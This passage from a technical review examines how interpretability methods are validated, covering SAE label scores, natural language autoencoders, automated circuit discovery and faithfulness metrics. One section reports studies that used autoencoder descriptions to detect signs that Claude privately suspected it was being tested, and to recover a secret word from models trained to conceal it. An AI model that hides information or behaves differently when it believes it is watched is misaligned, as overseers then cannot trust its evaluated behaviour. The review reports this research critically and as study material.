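Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, ignoring the label and the text. Over 500 random units, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code. If the marks in the passages where the unit doesn't fire were placed at random instead, the ninth-token rule would still score 0.880.

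How well such a rule can do depends only on how differently the two kinds of passage are marked. If $D$ is the total variation distance between the two patterns of marks, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D).$$

Chen proposes copying the marks from passages where the unit fires onto passages where it doesn't, but has not yet built such a test. If the patterns of marks were identical, a rule that uses only the marks could not do better than chance.

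The simulation test that OpenAI published in 2023 has a similar flaw. It puts the five passages with the strongest activity first. A rule that predicts activity in the first five passages and none in the rest had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it could not have used this cue.

The language models showed little sign of using the ninth-token cue either. When it pointed to the wrong answer, they usually answered correctly, though there were only 16 such cases for each model. Chen also had a commercial model called Jev score the labels of 49 units on the stored passages and on ordinary text cut at random points. The average correlation fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the ordinary text, but the units ranked similarly on both, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When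 Chen shuffled the labels among the units, Jev scored only 0.013 on the ordinary text. The labels therefore contain information, and Chen didn't show that published rankings are wrong. But we can learn little about a label from a score of 0.838 when a rule can score 0.979 without reading it, so Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score.

### Same unit, different score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked how much a label score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of passages from it, the language model that writes the labels, and the wording of each label. They did this for SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using detection, fuzzing, simulation and a fourth score called purity. Purity measures whether a unit's strongest activity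 is reserved for the labelled concept.

Together, these choices caused more variation than the design of the SAE for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. To measure how consistently individual units were scored, they used the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

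where the first variance is between units and the second is between repeated scores of the same unit. A value of 1 means that a unit always gets the same score. When only the random draw of passages changed, the estimates lay between −0.08 and 0.35. A value near zero means that the score reveals almost nothing lasting about the unit. For detection, simulation and purity, the ten best units in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

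Some of the variation in scores between collections of texts may be legitimate, because a unit for programming terms should behave differently on computer code than on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between two similar collections of general web text. Rewording a label changed the scores much less, at least for simulation and detection, which suggests that those scores depend on a label's meaning when the passages stay the same.

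These results are compatible with Chanin's, in which the average label score varied by only 0.5% between runs, because Chanin averaged over 1,000 units and most random errors cancelled out. An average can therefore be steady even when the individual scores are close to random, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses label scores to choose individual units for steering or for a circuit. Averaging also can't remove the effect of a choice that shifts all the scores in the same direction, such as using a different explainer, so averages from two papers may differ for reasons unrelated to their SAEs.

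### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary of units with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic for its Claude models. One language model, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description of it. A second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error of this round trip:

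$$\|h - R(V(h))\|_2^2$$

After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, adds that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves.

A successful round trip doesn't require the description to be true. Let $\pi$ be any reversible way of rewriting text, such as swapping the words "positive" and "negative". Suppose a new verbalizer writes $\pi(V(h))$, and a new reconstructor undoes the swap before it reads the text. Then

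$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)).$$

The error is exactly the same, but every statement about sentiment is now reversed. The two models train together and only need to use the same code.

Two other parts of the training keep the descriptions close to normal English. Before the round trips begin, both models learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting from that style. So the summaries, the penalty and the models' existing knowledge of English link the words to their usual meanings, and the round-trip score doesn't test that link.

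*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) develops this into a general objection. A description must distinguish an activation from others for the activation to be rebuilt from it, but it need not explain what the activation does. In the paper's example, a description lists apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about the model's choice could be true, false or missing without changing the score. Intervening on the activation would be a better test, because only a correct account of what the activation does should predict how the model responds when someone changes it.

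They also cite evidence from Anthropic's own experiments, in which researchers deleted single claims about the input text. Deleting a true claim affected reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim close to the topic affected it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. We would expect this if reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the topic rather than on whether it is true.

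*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes the most direct test, in which two autoencoders were trained on activations from the model Qwen2.5-7B. One started with Claude's normal descriptions of the texts, and the other with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Before the round-trip training, the second explained 33% of the variance, compared with 61% for the first. Afterwards, it explained 68%, compared with 70%. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 rated 99.3% of the second autoencoder's statements as wrong when it compared them with the texts.

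The autoencoder with the normal start was not much more truthful. During the round-trip training, its reconstruction improved, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 21% to 7.6%. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that false claims also became more common as reconstruction improved in three open models. Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 64% of its claims about themes correct but only 24% of its claims about details.

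False descriptions may score so well because they contain a few true words. Even when Claude made up everything else, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder given only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns that last word, still explained 67% of the variance. The false statements may also carry information indirectly, if Claude tends to invent different things about different texts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases where reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

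Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

The argument rules out the round trip as a test of truth, but the descriptions may still be useful if other evidence supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such evidence. In one case, a description suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and the lines then mostly ended in "mouse"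 or "house". In another case, an early version of Claude answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which only the questions had been translated. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases by describing how their activations differed from those of the original models.

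Šekrst and Geld accept that such checks are independent but doubt that they are available where people most want to use the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to look for signs that Claude suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. These signs were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only reflected how artificial a prompt looked would have shown the same pattern. The comparisons support the claim that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but only the description supports calling that state a belief about being tested.

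## Can a newly found circuit be checked against one found earlier?

A new circuit can contain over 90% of the components in a circuit found earlier and still do none of the task, so matching an older circuit is weak evidence. Circuits have an advantage over probes and labels because researchers can run them, disrupting everything outside the circuit to see whether the model still gives the same answers. Early work on automatic circuit discovery relied mainly on comparing new circuits with older ones, but newer work relies more on running the new circuits.

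### How hand-found circuits became the answer key

The best-known circuit found by hand is for indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers usually find such circuits. They choose a task and a way to measure performance, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to remove every part that seems unnecessary. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It starts with the whole computation graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each edge, meaning a connection from one component to a later one, it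 replaces the activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with a name changed. It removes edge $e$ from the current circuit $H$ for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher one gives a smaller circuit.

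Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by treating circuits from earlier papers as correct. They counted how many of those circuits' edges ACDC kept and how many other edges it kept by mistake. In one task, the model had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit earlier researchers had found by hand.

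But that circuit also came from patching, and it too depended on the choice of corrupted prompts, performance measure and threshold for ignoring small effects. The match shows that ACDC automates the earlier procedure well, which was its purpose. It is much weaker evidence that the procedure finds the right circuit. If patching misses a component because another compensates for it, both circuits will lack that component, and the omission will count as agreement.

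The results also depended heavily on the settings. IOI has "negative" heads, which make the right answer less likely. ACDC missed them when it measured the difference between the two names' logits (the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities), and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A researcher can check which settings recover a known circuit but can't do this on a new task, so good recovery on old tasks may overstate how well the method will do on new ones.

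Conmy and colleagues warned that the hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, leaves out this warning when it states that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for IOI and the number task, although ACDC had trouble with the negative heads.

### A cheaper approximation of patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). If $L$ is the measure of performance and $e$ is an edge's activation, then

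$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Activation patching measures the left side. The right side is what the change in $L$ would be if $L$ kept changing at the rate it has at the clean activation. Suppose $L = e - 0.4e^2$ and the corrupted prompt moves $e$ from 0 to 1. The real change is 0.6, but the slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching gives 1.

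EAP is essentially gradient times input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so it too gives a score of zero wherever the gradient is zero.

EAP recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues then checked how well EAP's individual edge scores approximated activation patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The fit was poor, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the effects measured by patching were typically about half as large as EAP's estimates. For the edges with the largest errors, the curve bent downwards, as in the example above.

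So a poor approximation of activation patching outperformed an algorithm that used actual patching at recovering circuits that people had found by patching. This is possible because recovery only requires the circuit's edges to score higher than other edges. Good recovery therefore doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

### Does the circuit do the task?

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, stopped scoring circuits by overlap and ran them instead. They gave GPT-2 small a clean prompt, replaced the activations on all edges outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, and measured performance $m$. The normalised faithfulness score is

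$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. On IOI, the average logit difference between the two names was 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit that reached 3.20 would score $3.17/3.77 \approx 0.84$. The score tests whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which is narrower than whether it describes the computation correctly.

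They also proposed EAP-IG, which borrows from integrated gradients. Instead of one gradient at the clean prompt, it averages the gradients at $m$ points between the corrupted input $x'$ and the clean input $x$:

$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Five points were enough. They compared EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks:

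| Task | Example prompt and answer | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | After a mention of Mary and John: "John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | Activation patching soon passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | EAP and EAP-IG trailed activation patching up to 500 edges, but both passed 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or more) | EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
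| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | At 2,000 edges, EAP was only halfway to full faithfulness, which a version of EAP-IG based on KL divergence reached |

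EAP failed at subject–verb agreement largely because it scored one edge too low, the connection from the word embeddings to the first MLP (a block that processes each word position separately). Without this edge, many of the chosen heads had no input from within the circuit. After Hanna and colleagues pruned such heads, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

Overlap is poor at detecting this kind of failure because it counts every part equally. If a circuit is a chain of ten edges and a method finds nine, the overlap is 90%, but no information gets through. In an extreme case on IOI, Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's nodes (its components) had a faithfulness of 0%. For the greater-than task, the corresponding circuit reached 51%. The hand-found IOI circuit leaves out the MLPs, so overlap with it couldn't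 have revealed a missing connection to an MLP.

### Which ranking is closer to activation patching?

A closer approximation to activation patching may explain why EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP, but the evidence depends on how closeness is measured. By Kendall's $\tau$ over all edges, EAP's ranking was significantly closer to that of activation patching, although its circuits were often less faithful. By Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, EAP-IG was closer on every task, with correlations above 0.8. EAP-IG also generally shared more of the top 50 or so edges with activation patching.

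Hanna and colleagues explain that most of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges hardly matter to any given task, so a ranking of all of them mostly reflects the order of irrelevant edges. Kendall's $\tau$ had the same problem when computed over all the words in a long review. A researcher who compared only the rankings of all edges would have chosen the worse method, while one who compared the top edges would usually have chosen the better one. But the top edges aren't a reliable guide either. On subject–verb agreement, from about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, even though EAP's circuit still barely worked at that size.

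### When two tasks share a circuit

Researchers also use overlap to argue that a model solves two tasks in the same way. Hanna and colleagues tested this inference by running each task's circuit on the other tasks. They added three tasks that they expected to share circuits with the original six, and for each task they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, for nodes and edges separately.

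Across all the pairs, overlap predicted faithfulness well, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. This is evidence for using overlap to compare circuits, but much of it comes from the extremes, where the result is expected. Circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks, and nearly identical ones usually do.

Intermediate levels of overlap were much less useful for predicting whether one task's circuit would work on another task. The circuits for hypernymy and capital-to-country had a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital-to-country, but the capital-to-country circuit had only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so no formula based on it alone could predict both numbers. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the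 other variant.

The asymmetry arises partly because the hypernymy circuit was much larger and worked moderately well on several other tasks. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried an asymmetric measure, the share of one circuit that the other contains. This measure captured the large circuit's advantage but led to new errors, such as overestimating how well the hypernymy circuit would do on the greater-than task.

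Overlap may still help identify components missing from a circuit. A faithful circuit can be incomplete, for example if it leaves out both a head that helps and one that hurts. If the hand-found circuit were known to be complete, overlap with it would reveal the omission. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this use but doubt that hand-found circuits are reliable enough for it.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

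Another way to check a location is to edit the model there. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to find where a model recalls a fact. Researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", restore one internal activation at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to trace facts to MLPs in the middle layers, then edited the weights there to change what the model recalled.

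If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that tracing results did not predict which layer was best for replacing a fact with a new one. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little. For one variant of the editing task, tracing results were somewhat related to edit success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

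This finding undermines the use of successful edits to confirm a traced location, since edits may succeed just as well at other locations. It doesn't prove that tracing was wrong, however. Restoring an activation shows that it carries enough information to bring back the answer, while an edit may work by overriding information from elsewhere. Probing and steering can favour different directions for a similar reason.

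### A benchmark without hand-found circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) scores circuits by running them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested four language models with up to 8 billion parameters on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Instead of judging one circuit at a chosen threshold, they measured faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and used the results to approximate two areas:

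$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. The two scores reward different things. A circuit that leaves out the negative heads may do the task better than the whole model and reach $f = 1.3$. That raises CPR, for which higher is better, but it adds to CMD, for which 0 is best. CMD is therefore the better score for someone who wants to know what the model does, including its mistakes.

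Part of the results for IOI shows how little the method of reference guarantees:

| CMD on IOI (lower is better) | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG with corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Activation patching measures the exact effect that EAP and EAP-IG approximate, yet on Qwen its circuits were much worse than theirs. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. A more basic limitation is that it tests each edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Either way, scoring EAP-IG on Qwen by its agreement with this run of activation patching would have penalised it for finding better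 circuits.

EAP also did better with corrupted prompts than with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark uses corrupted prompts to disrupt the rest of the model. But in a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the score didn't depend on the choice between the two, EAP's AUROC for identifying the right edges was higher with average activations (0.78) than with corrupted prompts (0.73). The difference is small and comes from a single model, but it suggests that part of the advantage of corrupted prompts on the benchmark came from using them both to find circuits and to judge them.

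A second part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a concept, such as the position of the right answer in a list, by swapping it between two runs. SAE units did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. For the final answer to easy science questions in Gemma-2 2B, swaps had the intended effect in 70% of cases with SAE units and 82% with neurons, averaged over layers. The researchers selected both kinds of unit by training on the swaps, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Distributed alignment search reached 88%, but it also learned its directions from the swaps.

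*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Unlike a consensus among attribution methods, the combined circuits were tested in a way that didn't depend on the methods agreeing.

### Correcting attribution patching

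Accuracy on single components still matters, because researchers often make claims about particular heads. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use activation patching as the reference and correct the error in the approximation. If patching changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the effect on the model's output score $M$ is

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

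where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In the earlier example, the second derivative is $-0.8$, so the next term is $-0.4$ and the estimate falls from 1 to the correct 0.6. The correction needs only one more backward pass, because the term can be computed without working out all of $H$.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it to 12th and raised the share of the top ten heads that matched activation patching from 80% to 90%. But a single correction can overshoot when $\delta$ is large. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

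More accurate scores usually gave more faithful circuits, but not always. On the MIB measures, the five-step version beat both EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings, all except IOI in Gemma-2 2B. There, the correction cut the error for the top five heads from 16.5% to 6.6%, but the CMD of its circuits was 0.054, worse than the 0.045 for plain EAP. These results are not strictly comparable, because the error concerns heads and the CMD concerns edges. Still, Zhang and Wang treat accurate scores for components and faithful circuits as separate goals. They found that GIM, a method aimed at faithful circuits, was less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks.

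### Optimising the score

Testing a circuit by running it doesn't require an older circuit, but it can introduce a different kind of circularity. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the KL-divergence version of EAP-IG "optimizes directly for the quantity by which circuits are subsequently judged". The paper presents this as an advantage, because the method and the test then have the same aim. But it also makes a good result less surprising, just as occlusion's perfect score on a word-deletion test is uninformative about occlusion.

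How much this matters depends on the test. Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by each task's own measure, not by KL divergence, so this version's success on hypernymy wasn't guaranteed in advance. They still worried that it had missed heads that lower performance. ACDC is a clearer case of circularity. On one task, Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence both to choose edges and to score the resulting circuits, although they scored them on new examples.

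Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on networks whose weights they had reset. Reassuringly, all the methods reached much lower KL divergence on the trained networks. But some, including one that learns by gradient descent which parts to keep, could also improve their score on the reset networks. They took this as a sign that these methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

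*Beyond Patching* itself uses the hand-found IOI circuit to support its method. The method finds circuits without patching, by looking for patterns shared by the gradients of the model's weights across different wordings of the same prompt. Of the seven heads that it assigned to IOI alone, six were in the circuit Wang and colleagues found, whereas seven random heads would include only one or two on average. Zhang and colleagues call this the strongest external validation available for a method of this type.

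That is too strong, since a circuit can also be tested by running it, as they did. But the match is better evidence than ACDC's match was. A mistake caused by patching could easily appear in both ACDC's circuit and the hand-found one, but is less likely to appear in a circuit that someone found without patching. So the six matching heads probably matter for IOI. The match doesn't show whether the seventh head is an error or one that Wang and colleagues missed.

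## Do causal tests escape the circle?

A causal test changes something that an explanation identifies as important and records whether the model's output changes. Such tests are appealing because they check the explanation against an observation of the model rather than against a second explanation. One such test runs a circuit while disrupting the rest of the network. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024), most tests of attribution scores are based on the idea that removing an important word or pixel should change the prediction significantly.

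A researcher running a causal test still has to decide what to remove, what to replace it with and what counts as success. Explanation methods have the same kinds of decisions built in. When a method and a test share those decisions, using the test to validate the method is partly circular.

### Three scores based on interventions

Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer for the input $x$. Some explanations are rationales, meaning sets of words that supposedly account for the answer. For a rationale $R$, let $x^R$ be the input with only those words left and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with only those words deleted. Jay DeYoung and colleagues, who built ERASER, proposed two scores:

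$$\text{sufficiency gap} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A small sufficiency gap means that the rationale alone nearly supports the answer. High comprehensiveness means that the model loses much of its confidence without the rationale. (Most papers call the gap simply "sufficiency", although lower values are better.)

Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, applies to attribution methods. It tests whether their scores predict the size of the change in the output. If $\phi$ lists one score per feature and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses, then

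$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The researcher subtracts $I$ from the input, measures how far the output falls, and compares this with the fall predicted by the attribution scores, $\phi \cdot I$. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

### One review, opposite verdicts

Suppose a film review contains the words "superb", "brilliant" and "funny", and let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is deleted. The model's probability for "Positive" is

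$$s = 0.6\,\mathrm{OR}(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3,$$

where OR is 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. With all three words present, $s = 1$.

| Rationale | Output with only the rationale | Sufficiency gap | Output without the rationale | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.6 | **0.4** | 1.0 | 0 |
| "funny" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.4** |

"Superb" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it supports more of the answer by itself. "Funny" is better by comprehensiveness, because nothing replaces it when it is missing, whereas "brilliant" fully replaces a missing "superb". Both calculations are exact, so more data or more careful measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

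Longer rationales don't remove the conflict. As a two-word rationale, "superb" and "funny" have a perfect sufficiency gap of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4. "Superb" and "brilliant" have a worse gap, 0.4, but a higher comprehensiveness, 0.6.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity can also conflict with both of these scores. Its example is a model with four yes-or-no features and three explanations of the same output, each of which scores best on exactly one of the three tests. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the conflict doesn't depend on unusual model behavior.

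A good sufficiency score can also be weaker evidence than it seems. For images, researchers usually keep the highest-ranked pixels, replace the rest with uninformative ones, and check that the output hardly changes. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, argue that inferring causes from this test is suspect. They borrow two terms from logic, where a system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it proves no false ones. The usual test checks completeness but not soundness. If a few pixels from a photograph of a horse are enough for the network to answer "horse", but a few others would be enough for it to answer "aeroplane", the first set is weak evidence about why the network answered "horse".

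### When the test repeats the method

For a one-word rationale, comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when that word is deleted, which is also the word's leave-one-out score. Choosing the word with the highest leave-one-out score therefore guarantees the best possible result on this test, whether or not leave-one-out is a good method. The guarantee doesn't hold for longer rationales. Leave-one-out gives "superb", "brilliant" and "funny" the scores 0, 0 and 0.4, so its top two words would be "funny" and one of the others, with a comprehensiveness of 0.4. Deleting "superb" and "brilliant" together would give 0.6.

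Infidelity is more flexible, but the flexibility lets the researcher choose the winner. Shapley values divide the 0.6 equally between "superb" and "brilliant", which gives scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Whether they beat leave-one-out depends on how many words the test deletes at a time:

| Method and scores | Infidelity, deleting one word | Infidelity, deleting two words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (0, 0, 0.4) | **0** | 0.12 |
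| Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.06 | **0.06** |

Leave-one-out has no error when the test deletes single words, because its scores are the observed changes. If the test deletes pairs of words instead, leave-one-out predicts no change in the output when both "superb" and "brilliant" are removed, but the output falls by 0.6.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proves general results of this kind. As the changes to the input shrink towards zero, the explanation with the lowest infidelity becomes the gradient. When the test instead deletes groups of features with particular probabilities, the best explanation corresponds to the Shapley values. The paper presents these results as a way of unifying existing methods, but they also imply that "lowest infidelity" has little meaning until researchers say which changes they made to the input and why.

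Large evaluations can build in the same advantage. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to four models that classify documents, label the entries on forms and receipts, and answer questions about documents. Of its 17 scores, those that replace features with a fixed value used the same values and feature groups as the explanation methods. One score, faithfulness estimation, is the correlation between a method's attributions and the fall in output when the test replaces one group at a time. Feature ablation, one of the 13 methods, computes exactly those falls, and it did considerably better on this score than every method except occlusion, a close relative that replaces everything inside a sliding window.

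Occlusion also had the best average rank for faithfulness, and Saifullah and colleagues judge it the most faithful method overall. Shared replacement values probably helped, but they can't fully explain the result, because LIME and KernelSHAP used the same values and missed the top four. Raw attention weights ranked in the top four without depending on any replacement value.

### Inputs the model never saw

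If a researcher deletes three words from a review, the remaining text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may then fall because it lost information, or because it handles broken sentences badly. Either cause raises the comprehensiveness score and so counts as evidence for the rationale. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because an input with only two or three words left is even less like the training data.

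Images need a replacement value as well, because a pixel must have some colour. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that which attribution method did best depended on this value. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and compared four methods. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with those the method ranked highest, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Gradient times input did best when the replacement was the dataset's average colour, but a version of SHAP did best when each replaced pixel got a random colour.

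The network received images in which the average colour was coded as zero, which is also the implicit baseline of gradient times input. The method therefore came first when the test shared its baseline and lost its lead when the test used a different one. One network isn't enough to show that this was the reason, but a shared baseline can hide an error. For example, a network might recognise elephants by their grey skin in a dataset whose average colour is the same grey. Gradient times input would give the skin pixels a score of zero because their input values are zero. The test would then replace grey with the same grey, so the output wouldn't change and the skin would wrongly appear not to matter.

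Tomsett and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance which replacement keeps an image close to those the network was trained on. Saifullah and colleagues choose one experimentally, by replacing random parts of many documents with each candidate value and selecting the one that reduces the model's accuracy least. For LayoutLMv3, a model that reads both the text and the image of a page, they selected a special mask token for words and the average image for pixels. They reason that every candidate removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the input being unfamiliar to the model. But candidates may differ in how much information they remove. A replacement that left half of the information in place would reduce accuracy only a little and would be selected, even though it would make a poor test.

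### Retraining the model

Another solution is to train a model on incomplete inputs. In remove and retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, researchers compute an attribution map for every training image and replace the highest-ranked pixels. They then train a new network with the same design on the altered images. If its accuracy drops sharply, the attribution method supposedly identified the important pixels. Images with replaced pixels should resemble the new network's training data.

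But the retrained model is a different network and may learn to solve the task in another way. Suppose the original model uses only "superb", and nearly every review with "superb" also contains "brilliant". After researchers delete "superb" from the training data, the new model can learn to use "brilliant" and be just as accurate. A correct explanation of the original model would then fail ROAR. The removal can also reveal the label, because replacing all the pixels of a horse leaves a horse-shaped hole that a new network could learn to recognise. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information remains in the data, which may differ from what the original network used. Tomsett and colleagues add that ROAR needs a lot of computing power and can only score a method over a whole dataset, not an individual map.

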